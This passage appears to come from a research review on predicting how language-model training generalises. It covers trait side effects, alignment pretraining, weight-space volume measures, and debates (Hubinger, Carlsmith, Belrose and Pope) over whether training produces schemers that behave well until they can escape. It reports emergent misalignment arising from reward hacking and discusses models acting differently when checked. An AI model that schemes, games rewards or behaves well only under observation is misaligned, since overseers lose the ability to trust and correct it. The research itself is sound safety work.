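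Experiments suggest that fine-tuning can act along a single direction. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait generates innocuous data, such as sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the data picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the student's activations moved steadily towards the teacher's direction for the trait over the first 1,000 training steps. When a student was trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity of its activations to that direction stayed at about 0.1. People would be unlikely to spot the trait by reading the numbers, so a forecast based on what the training data appear to be about would fail here.

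Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea for emergent misalignment. They averaged the shift in activations that fine-tuning produced on the training prompts, then added this average to the original model's activations on other questions. This brought the activations closer to those of the fine-tuned model in the middle layer, but not always in the last layer.

This kind of forecast covers only traits that somebody has written prompts for. The direction may also mix the trait with something else, since a model told that it has no safety constraints may become more obedient as well as more harmful. And because the forecast gives one number for the whole model, it may correctly predict a shift towards honesty without distinguishing whether the model learned "be honest" or "be honest when checked".

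### Which traits move together

Daniel Tan, a researcher, wants to steer language models towards intended generalisations and away from others such as scheming. He tries not to call this subject "inductive bias", and explained why to a reader who had understood the term to mean something much lower-level than scheming. The reader asked whether this understanding was wrong, whether the term was a metaphor, or whether Tan believed that low-level biases could account for properties like scheming.

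Tan agreed that the levels differ. He wants an empirical science of generalisation that deals directly with the propensities people care about. He still draws on older theory for ideas. For example, research on how networks lose the ability to learn might suggest ways to stop later fine-tuning from removing good behaviour. He also expects the starting weights to matter, because a network may learn a policy more easily if it already contains circuitry that the policy can reuse. Any higher-level theory would have to be consistent with what is known about simpler cases, but it should also answer questions that theories of those cases leave open.

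A preference for "do harm" over "write insecure code" is an inductive bias in the usual sense, so I think the disagreement about the word is minor. Tan's more important claim is that we should measure propensities first and look for the theory afterwards.

Hunter and colleagues tested how strengthening one trait affects others, on a larger scale than most studies. They strengthened 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy and caring about the user, one at a time in three models. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 50 answers that displayed the trait, then used a judge to measure all the other traits. They expressed each change in standard deviations of a rescaled score. The typical change in another trait was about a quarter of the change in the intended one.

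They also compared ways of forecasting these side effects:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best result | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that target no trait | 0.34 |
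| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Side effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The best method is to run the experiment on another model. Developers could use this to test a dataset on a small model before using it on a large one, though two of the three models here were versions of the same Qwen model. System prompts take even less compute because they need no training.

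The third row makes it harder to read the side effects as links between traits, because its forecast ignores which trait the training targeted. Much of the change seems to be a general drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was towards the pre-trained model it was made from, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits. Fine-tuning on almost anything apparently undid some of the character that earlier training had given the model.

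In a small test of theory, Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 several hypotheses to base its forecasts on, including that training picks up the simplest feature that fits the data. None of them led to clearly better forecasts than Claude's own judgement. Simplicity may still determine what the models learned, but even a very capable forecaster gained little from the idea without a way to measure how simple a trait is.

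Some side effects came from training on traits that sound harmless. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, and training it to be cooperative raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Based on human psychology, one would expect cooperation training to lower that compliance. The training answers may partly explain these side effects because, as Hunter and colleagues point out, natural answers never express just one trait.

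### Text about AI in pre-training

If the starting weights matter as much as Tan expects, developers might change a model's later behaviour by changing its pre-training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

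The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. They had written the documents to match the scenarios taken from articles on AI safety, but not those taken from textbooks.

| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
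| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence, because a model could do well on the matched scenarios by recalling documents about nearly the same situation. In that column, stories of aligned AI helped a great deal, and more than removing the discussion of AI altogether. Stories of misaligned AI made no difference.

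Much of the benefit survived later training. After identical fine-tuning on conversations and preferences, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose pre-training included stories about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model whose pre-training included stories about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Adding the stories about aligned AI only in the last 1% of pre-training worked almost as well as including them throughout.

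Reading stories about aligned AI greatly improved the models' behaviour in the scenarios, which test them before they are fine-tuned on bad examples. But it did not protect them from emergent misalignment, which depends on how they generalise from those examples. A model's default behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to its inductive bias during later training, even when both concern the same trait.

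The scenarios were also simple, since the models only had to choose between two options and did not have to carry out the chosen action. Models of this size cannot do the long tasks with tools where misalignment would be most worrying. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning, which now plays a large part in training leading models.

### Learning traits from rewards

In most of these experiments, a model copied examples that somebody had written. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, so the side effects may be quite different. Hunter and colleagues compared the two methods by using the judge's score for each trait as a reward. The side effects correlated at only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on examples, even though the intended traits were the same. Each run lasted at most 15 steps of 80 answers, or 1,200 answers, so the results are weak evidence of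 what a longer run would produce.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to fine-tuning. The equation divides the change in a trait's average into two parts, selection and transmission. Selection depends on whether answers with the trait earn more reward. Suppose half of a model's answers sound boastful, and 60% of the boastful answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If training reinforces answers in proportion to how often they are correct, the boastful share rises from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, although boasting itself earned no reward. Transmission covers any other change, such as the model's new answers being less boastful than the ones that training reinforced.

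The experiments tracked features in a model's activations while it learned to answer correctly, and compared the equation's predictions with separate measurements of each feature. The predictions agreed with the measured changes, both over all of training and among the smaller changes later on. For one feature, the estimates for selection and transmission had opposite signs, so a forecast based only on what the reward favoured would have overstated the change or got its direction wrong.

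This approach needs only samples of the model's answers, their rewards and a way to score the trait, so it doesn't require judging whether the trait is simple. But the samples have to come from the current model. As training continues, the model develops new ways to earn reward, and a trait that was unrelated to reward at the start may become useful later. A long-range forecast would have to predict those changes as well.

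Anthropic researchers have seen emergent misalignment arise from rewards in more realistic conditions. Domingues and colleagues attribute it to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which summarises the work, standard alignment training then made the model behave safely on chat-like prompts, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. Text in the style of pre-training documents eliminated it by breaking the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. How far the misbehaviour spread therefore depended on what the model had learned to associate with cheating, which nobody could have inferred from the reward.

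## How much of weight space a solution occupies

When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude to forecast traits from simplicity, it had no way to measure how simple a trait is. One candidate measure is the share of weight space, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights, that a solution occupies. Many settings can produce the same behaviour. If training is about equally likely to reach any setting that fits the data, it will usually end in the solution that occupies the largest share.

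### Functions under random weights

Suppose we draw all of a network's weights at random, as developers do before training. The probability of a function f, written P(f), is the fraction of draws for which the network computes f. This is different from the complexity of such random functions, which *Neural Redshift* examined.

Suppose a network with two weights receives two bits, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of w1x1 + w2x2. If w1 is larger than w2 in absolute value, the network copies x1 or reverses it, depending on the sign of w1. Otherwise it copies or reverses x2, depending on the sign of w2. When both weights come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, each of these four functions has a probability of 1/4, and the other 12 functions of two bits have a probability of zero.

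Now suppose the two bits are equal in every training example and the label is their shared value. "Copy x1" and "copy x2" both fit the data, and each accounts for half of the weight settings that fit. If we record the first bit as +2 or −2 instead, the share of "copy x1" rises to about 70%. P(f) therefore depends on how we represent the inputs, just as frequency does.

In general, if a function has to match every training label, then

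P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

for each function that fits, and zero for the rest. P(data) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. A procedure called guess and check samples from this posterior: draw random weights, discard them if the network gets any training label wrong, and repeat until one fits.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured P(f) for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They sampled up to 10 billion settings of the weights and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in roughly 1.1% of samples. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability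 of about 3 × 10^−39.

To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a fixed order and computed the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting string, which is low when the string repeats earlier stretches of itself. All the common functions had low complexity. This agrees with a general bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are the same for every function. The bound does not prove that networks favour simple functions. It only limits how probable a complex function can be, and a function with a short program, such as parity, can still be improbable.

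### Comparing random sampling with gradient descent

Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples the weights that fit the data almost uniformly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested how well this assumption predicts what trained networks do. They trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. Each run started from different random weights and stopped as soon as the network fitted the training set. They identified each trained network by its labels on 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways.

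Guessing weights at random would almost never find a network that fits 10,000 labels, so the researchers estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks. They drew a million labellings from it. The labellings that appeared both in these draws and among the trained networks accounted for 99.96% of the draws and 97.70% of the trained networks. For the most common labellings, the probability under training and the probability under the Gaussian process typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

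The neural tangent kernel did worse, even though it is supposed to describe training by gradient descent. The labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues suspect this may be due to the kernel's assumption of infinitely small training steps. For these networks, at least, the functions that random weights produce most often were a better guide to the outcome of training than the kernel was.

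The comparison identifies a network by its answers on 100 images, so it counts two networks as the same if they agree on those images, though they may disagree on others. A million training runs are also unlikely to produce an outcome with a probability of one in a billion. These limitations are serious if the behaviour we care about is rare.

The agreement does not hold for every network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider, and describe a case where it is provably worse than gradient descent. They also prove that it generalises better as networks get deeper. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other because they used training sets of different sizes. In binary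 networks, a simplified kind of network, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

### Many complex functions against a few simple ones

Even if random sampling and training agree, a simplicity bias might not be the reason that networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They again used seven-bit functions, this time with ten-layer tanh networks. The random functions of these networks become more complex as the weights get larger, so they compared initial weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8. They trained each network on 64 inputs and tested it on the other 64.

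On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias toward simple functions made many more errors. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the other network typically learned a simpler one. Both did poorly on very complex targets, where this bias helps little.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, so complex functions could still be more probable as a group. If P(f) is proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. This is roughly what happened in the network with the stronger bias.

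Suppose instead that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.8K). A function with a complexity of 50 is then about a trillion times as probable as one with a complexity of 100. But there are 2^50 times as many functions with a complexity of 100, so together they are about 1,000 times as probable as all those with a complexity of 50. A small change in the strength of the bias can therefore reverse which group the learned function is likely to come from.

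Mingard and colleagues also used this approach to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs has about a (1 − e)^m chance of fitting m randomly chosen training examples. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of about 0.1%. For each level of complexity, they averaged this chance over the five functions closest to the target, then multiplied the average by the total probability of that level under random weights. The predictions matched the main trends in what 1,000 trained networks learned, across several targets and training set sizes.

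This method makes a forecast without any training runs, using the target and a sample of untrained networks. But it predicts the complexity of the learned function, and two rules of equal complexity can differ completely in meaning. It also ignores feature learning, which Mingard and colleagues expect to be important on large datasets. They think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimiser adds to those present before training.

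### The volume around a trained network

Because nobody can count how often random weights produce a language model, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a trained model and estimates its local volume, which is how much of the surrounding weight space behaves like the model.

Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, choose a random direction and measure how far they can move before the network's predictions change too much. The limit is usually an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.01, which measures how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. If r is the distance in a given direction and n is the number of weights, the region's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. In practice, they weight each point by its probability density under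 the distribution of initial weights, so the volume equals the chance that randomly drawn initial weights land in the region.

Because n is so large, a few long directions contain almost all of the volume. With 4,810 weights, a direction 10% longer than another contributes about 10^199 times as much volume. A random sample of directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones, so the estimate is in effect a lower bound. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose obtained much larger, and therefore better, estimates by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the unequal sampling. They judged which directions are flat from statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects.

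For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000 that randomly drawn weights would behave like the trained model. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability gives the information needed to specify the model's behaviour, about 1.2 billion bits or 39 bits per weight. That is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store a weight, so the estimate is far from an efficient description of the model. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

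Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 normally and another with an added incentive to do badly on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network still fitted the ordinary training images but generalised worse, and its final volume was smaller. The difference appeared even when they measured volume only on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

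This is one of the more encouraging results for alignment, because the measurement detected a difference in how the networks generalise, using data on which their answers did not reveal it. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Pythia's volume also shrank as the model learned more. A small volume can therefore mean that a network has learned a lot, and only a comparison with a similarly trained network can suggest that something is wrong.

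### The local learning coefficient

Instead of estimating a volume, researchers can measure how quickly it shrinks as they tighten the limit on the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the loss at the solution. For small ε,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in this sense, because the network can reach nearly the same loss with less precise weights.

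Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w1² + w2², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w1², the second weight does not affect it, and the region is a strip with area 4√ε, so λ = ½. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the strip has an area of 0.04.

If the loss is (w1w2)², either weight can vary freely as long as the other is close to zero. The low-loss region is a cross with an area of about 0.22 at the same ε. It also has λ = ½, but a logarithmic factor makes its area larger than the strip's.

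Small differences in λ can correspond to large differences in volume. At ε = 0.0001, ε^λ is 10^−8 for λ = 2 and 10^−12 for λ = 3, so the solution with λ = 2 has 10,000 times the volume if the constants in front of ε^λ are equal. If the constant for λ = 3 were 10,000 times as large, the volumes would be the same at this ε, and the solution with λ = 2 would have the larger volume only at smaller ε.

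When the loss is approximately quadratic and every direction in weight space affects it, the exponent λ is half the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose found this value for Pythia across a range of limits on the KL divergence. Research that uses the training loss generally finds lower values. Scherlis and Belrose think the difference comes from using KL divergence or from weighting points by their initial probability. With their method, the exponent does little to distinguish two networks of the same size, although their volumes can still differ.

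### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, connects this coefficient to Bayesian learning. The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on how well its weights fit the data and on how many of them fit nearly that well. For n training examples, the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is approximately

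nλ_loss + λ log n,

where λ_loss is the loss per example at the solution, λ is its local learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lower total has the higher posterior probability. The second term appears because weights with an excess loss of up to about 1/n per example still fit n examples nearly as well as the best ones. The volume of these weights is about (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

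*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) uses this trade-off to argue that perfect training data may not be enough for alignment. Suppose the data fully specify the intended behaviour, so that an aligned network has the lowest possible loss. A shortcut that produces that behaviour on most inputs may have a slightly higher loss but a lower λ. The posterior then puts more probability on the shortcut until there are enough examples for its higher loss to outweigh its lower λ.

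For example, suppose the shortcut fails on one training example in 10,000, each failure adds 5 to the loss, and its λ is 10 lower than the intended solution's. Its average loss is then 0.0005 higher. The shortcut is still favored as long as n/log n is below 10/0.0005 = 20,000, which means up to about 248,000 examples. A training set of that size contains about 25 examples on which the shortcut fails, so developers could include examples that penalize the shortcut and still get it.

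The formula describes Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers trained on in-context linear regression moved between solutions in the order the theory suggests. The networks first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that fitted the training data better.

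In that experiment, though, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training data. Under the theory, simplicity can help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned behaviour to be complex because human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions. This is plausible, but they have not measured λ for an aligned network and a misaligned one. A network could also implement "do what these people would want" by reusing what it has learned about people, which might take little extra precision in the weights.

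When two rules fit the data equally well, the first term cancels and the simpler rule is favored by a factor of about n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference between the rules' coefficients. With a million examples and a difference of 0.5, this factor is 1,000. More checkable questions would therefore strengthen whatever preference already exists between "be honest" and "be honest when checked". In Marty and colleagues' compression account, by contrast, the simpler rule's advantage stays constant as examples are added.

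### From single networks to concepts

To use either measure on honesty, researchers must first build networks to compare. The control experiments for an ambiguous-training test would produce these networks, because they train a separate copy of the model on each rule. Researchers could then measure each copy's volume or coefficient on checkable questions, which both copies should fit equally well. This experiment would be useful, but it would cover only the rules that researchers had listed.

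Scherlis and Belrose measured volume relative to random initial weights, but fine-tuning starts from one particular pre-trained model. A solution could occupy a large share of all of weight space but almost none of the region that a short fine-tuning run can reach. A forecast for fine-tuning would therefore need to count weights close to the pre-trained ones more heavily.

Even a good estimate of the volume around one honest network would not give the total volume of honest networks. It leaves out equivalent copies of that network. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 40 units generally gives 40!, or about 8 × 10^47, copies of each solution. Leaving them out usually doesn't affect a comparison between two networks with the same architecture, because both have equally many. The estimate also leaves out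 networks that are honest but compute different functions. This can skew a comparison between honesty and deception, because there may be many more or far fewer honest functions than deceptive ones.

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that shows what a complete comparison would require. If A and B are two sets of weights that both have low training loss, then

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

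A set's density is how much more likely training is to end at a typical point in the set than a random draw is to land there. According to one version of the volume hypothesis, the ratio of volumes usually matters more than the ratio of densities. If A contained all the honest networks and B all the deceptive ones, the formula would give how much more likely training is to produce an honest network than a deceptive one. The local methods estimate the volume around one member of A or B, which isn't enough to calculate either ratio.

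The neighbourhood around an honest network can include networks that lie in rare situations, so its volume may not represent honesty alone. Suppose a network answers honestly with 99% probability, and changing its weights reduces this to 1% on one question in a million. The KL divergence on that question is about 4.5, but the average rises by only 0.0000045, far below the limit of 0.01. A stricter limit would help only if the test data included those rare situations, and Scherlis and Belrose used just 20 text sequences for Pythia.

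They hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming, backdoors and other hidden behaviour, but they did not test this. Soligo and colleagues probably came closest to applying this approach to values when they compared general and narrow misalignment, but they measured how stable each kind is rather than how much of weight space it occupies, though the two are related.

Researchers have also estimated the local learning coefficient for single features inside GPT-2-small. They treated a feature's value as the output of a smaller network and measured how precisely the weights had to be set to preserve it. They compared 500 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many directions, with 500 random directions in the same layer. The estimates averaged about 61 for the features and 22 for the random directions. Using a single cut-off on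 the estimate to separate the two groups would misclassify about 0.4% of the 1,000 cases.

A simpler test, which replaced a feature with its average value and measured how much the model's output changed, did almost as well, with an error of 1%. The absolute numbers may also be unreliable, because the researchers chose the estimation settings by hand and earlier estimates of this kind have sometimes been implausible, even when they ranked networks correctly. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because a model's activations vary more in some directions than in others.

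Researchers could apply this approach to a direction already linked to deception. A high coefficient would suggest that computing the feature requires finely tuned weights, but it would not show whether the model uses the feature to deceive people or to recognise deception in what it reads.

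## What the gap means for predicting learned goals

Some researchers have drawn conclusions about scheming without such measurements. They start from a general bias, such as a preference for simple solutions, and infer which goals training will favour. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued this way in detail in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and concluded that training advanced systems will produce schemers by default.

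Hubinger distinguishes scheming from ordinary dishonesty. A language model may reproduce a common programming bug even though it could write the correct code, but it has no further purpose in doing so. A schemer behaves well so that it can get through training and pursue its own goal later. During training it acts just like a system with the intended goal, so only inductive bias can determine which one developers get. Hubinger thought researchers understood this bias poorly, so he worked out the consequences of two scenarios.

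### Whether the route through training matters

Under high path dependence, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, depending on what each run learns first. As evidence, Hubinger cited separate fine-tunings of BERT on the same data, which sometimes generalised alike and sometimes completely differently. Under low path dependence, all runs arrive at roughly the same simple solution. For this he cited grokking, in which networks eventually learn the exact algorithm, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent and random sampling produce similar functions. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought the truth could lie anywhere in between.

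The evidence for convergence is about networks' outputs. Lin's transformers learned modular addition using waves whose frequencies depended on the random initial weights, so two networks can give the same answer to every sum and still compute it differently. A schemer and an aligned system also produce the same outputs on every training example. So even if outputs always converged, training might produce a schemer in one run and an aligned system in the next.

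In the high path dependence case, Hubinger assumes that training covers such varied situations that the system has to understand exactly what its developers want. Early in training it has only proxies, such as "go right" in CoinRun. He compares three ways training could proceed from there.

1. Training can perfect the proxies until they match the intended goal. This has to happen before the system understands how its training works. Hubinger thinks it unlikely, because improving a nearly correct proxy earns little extra reward, while learning more about the world earns a lot.

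2. Training can replace the proxies with a pointer to the system's own knowledge of what the developers want. The pointer has to be exact. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually ends up with its mother, but not if the first thing it saw was a person. Hubinger expects a long series of corrections with a small benefit each.

3. Training can stretch a proxy into a long-term goal. A system that wants coins for ever, and understands its training, has a reason to do exactly what the developers want for now. Its performance at once becomes as good as its understanding allows, and training then has no reason to change the goal.

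The argument depends on the lengths of these routes, which nobody has measured. Making a network care about something for ever may not be a small change to its weights. Hubinger also considers only one route to each outcome, though he accepts that a full analysis would add up all of them. Tice and colleagues' stories about aligned AI worked almost as well in the last 1% of pre-training as they did throughout, which is mild evidence against a strong effect of order. But that result concerns choices in simple scenarios, which may be a poor guide to goals.

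Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished systems by simplicity and speed. He divides each system into a model of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. Every capable system needs the first two, so he judges simplicity only by the length of the goal's description. A system with the intended goal built in has to store the whole goal, while another kind stores only a pointer to it. A schemer can store any long-term goal, however simple, and work out what the developers want whenever it needs to. Its advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

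A bias towards speed favours the other systems, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning to get from its own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger thinks this matters little because he expects developers to move away from such a bias. He infers this from experiments in which the smallest networks that could fit their training data generalised worst. But a network with fewer weights also has a shorter description, so the same experiments could count against a bias towards simplicity, which he expects to grow.

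### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains a related argument that does not need a measure of simplicity. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a very wide range of long-term goals could motivate a schemer. In that sense there are more schemers that earn high reward, so we should expect training to select one, other things being equal. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think that training avoids them all.

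Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs.

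They work this out for an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit all the examples. The share of those that also get more than half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate, but networks do generalise to unseen sums. The parody also predicts that larger networks will generalise worse, since they can express more of the bad functions, but in practice wider networks usually generalise better.

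Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose there is one intended goal and 1,000 goals that would lead to scheming. Scheming is 99.9% likely if every goal gets the same probability, but 50% likely if we assign equal probability to "schemes" and "does not scheme".

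Carlsmith answered in the comments on the essay with an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should give Chinese a high probability. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf another day, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting the options failed to predict his leisure, but we learn little from that about his taste in food. We would learn more if he had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another city.

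The fact that networks generalise could be either kind of evidence. It counts against scheming only if it shows a bias toward some property that aligned systems have and schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what that property is. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but we would still need to know whether schemers are simpler.

The parody defeats the strict version of the argument by showing that a large number of possibilities need not have a large total probability. The hazy version is still a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't measure what training tends to produce, and even a little evidence about that should count for more.

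### Functions or algorithms

Hubinger rejects the parody for another reason, which is that it counts functions. He thinks we should count algorithms, meaning the programs or weight settings that compute those functions. Functions can differ widely in how many programs compute them.

Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, and the computer ignores whatever follows a complete instruction. A rule that takes 5 bits leaves 15 that can take any value, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs compute it. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves only 5, so 32 programs compute it. A random program is therefore 1,024 times as likely to compute the shorter rule, and ranking rules by how many programs compute them gives the same order as ranking them from shortest to longest.

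In the addition experiment, a program that memorises its answers can give any answers to the unseen sums, but it has to store the right answers to the 992 training examples. Each stored answer takes about 14.3 bits, so all 992 take about 14,200. A program that adds properly might take 1,000 bits. If so, a random program that fits the data is overwhelmingly likely to add properly, and the parody's conclusion no longer follows.

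A schemer does not have this disadvantage. Its program might consist of planning machinery followed by a goal. If almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to behave well in training, the bits that specify the goal can be nearly arbitrary and the training answers will still be right. An aligned system needs particular bits there. The parody leaves out this difference between overfitting and scheming.

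But the reply assumes that training has already produced a planner with a separate place for a goal, that a random string in that place would be a workable long-term goal, and that networks resemble programs in the relevant respects. Whether more weight settings produce schemers than aligned systems is an empirical question. Answering it would require estimating the volumes of whole sets of networks, but existing methods estimate the volume around a single network.

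### Betrayal as a high-frequency function

Belrose and Pope think that what we know about inductive bias is evidence against scheming. Networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. But a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it is no longer in a test and could escape.

Research on functions of bits gives this argument some support. Let c be +1 in training and −1 when a betrayal could succeed. Let h be the action the developers want and g the action a schemer would take if it were free to, both written as ±1. The schemer's behaviour then equals h when c is +1 and g when c is −1, which is the same formula as "be honest when checked".

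During training, c is always +1, so h alone fits the data just as well and has a lower degree. The minimum-degree rule of Abbe and colleagues predicts that the network will learn h and ignore the cue.

Carlsmith's reply to the essay suggests what is missing. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so a training bias toward models that behave alike in both may not rule it out. Suppose the network already contains a planner, and let a be the action it outputs for the schemer's goal. In training, a always equals h, because good behaviour is the schemer's best strategy there. The rule "do a" has degree 1, like "do h", and contains no switch between two modes. When betrayal becomes possible, the planner outputs a different action, but the rule stays the same.

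Written in terms of c, h and g, "do a" is still the abrupt function above. So the low-frequency argument works if the network can easily read off the right action but not the planner's recommendation, and it fails if the network can easily read off both. Frequency is a poor measure of deception in general because it depends on the choice of coordinates in this way.

A constant goal can produce sudden changes in behavior. A chess program always tries to win, but moving a single pawn can completely change its best move. Networks still learn to play chess well because training rewards them for getting these changes right. Training never rewards a betrayal, so if a network acquires a planner that can serve a hidden goal, it must do so for some other reason, perhaps because planning helps with long tasks. We cannot infer how likely that is from frequency.

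Belrose and Pope also briefly mention that deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. This argument was stronger when models answered in a single pass, before they could write out their reasoning and spread a long chain over many passes. Belrose and Pope also point out that isolated parts of the brain, such as those that process language, do not scheme. But Carlsmith had in mind systems trained to carry out long projects in the world, and the brain's language areas are not trained that way.

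They conclude that the spontaneous emergence of scheming deserves a very low probability, "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but does not justify a probability that low. That would require positive evidence about the bias of training, which is the least detailed part of the essay.

### How many bits a goal takes

Both sides appeal to simplicity. Description length is supposed to make this precise by counting the bits needed to specify a goal in some language. A simplicity prior gives a goal that takes K bits a weight proportional to 2^−K. If two goals fit the training data equally well and one takes 10 fewer bits, the prior favours the shorter one by 1,024 (2^10) to 1.

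Hubinger describes the difficulty of alignment in bits. If training favours schemers by 10 bits, he thinks developers could perhaps make up the difference with a modest measure such as combining several models. If it favours them by 10,000 bits, they may have to change training fundamentally. He did not know which was closer to the truth. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 1,000 to 1 against scheming is about 10 bits in the other direction, so it differs from even Hubinger's mild case by about 20 bits, or a factor of about a million in the odds.

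The choice of language can make up a difference of this size. Suppose that one language has a short word for coins, while another has a short expression for what a system's operators intend:

| Goal | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Collect coins for ever | 10 bits | 18 bits |
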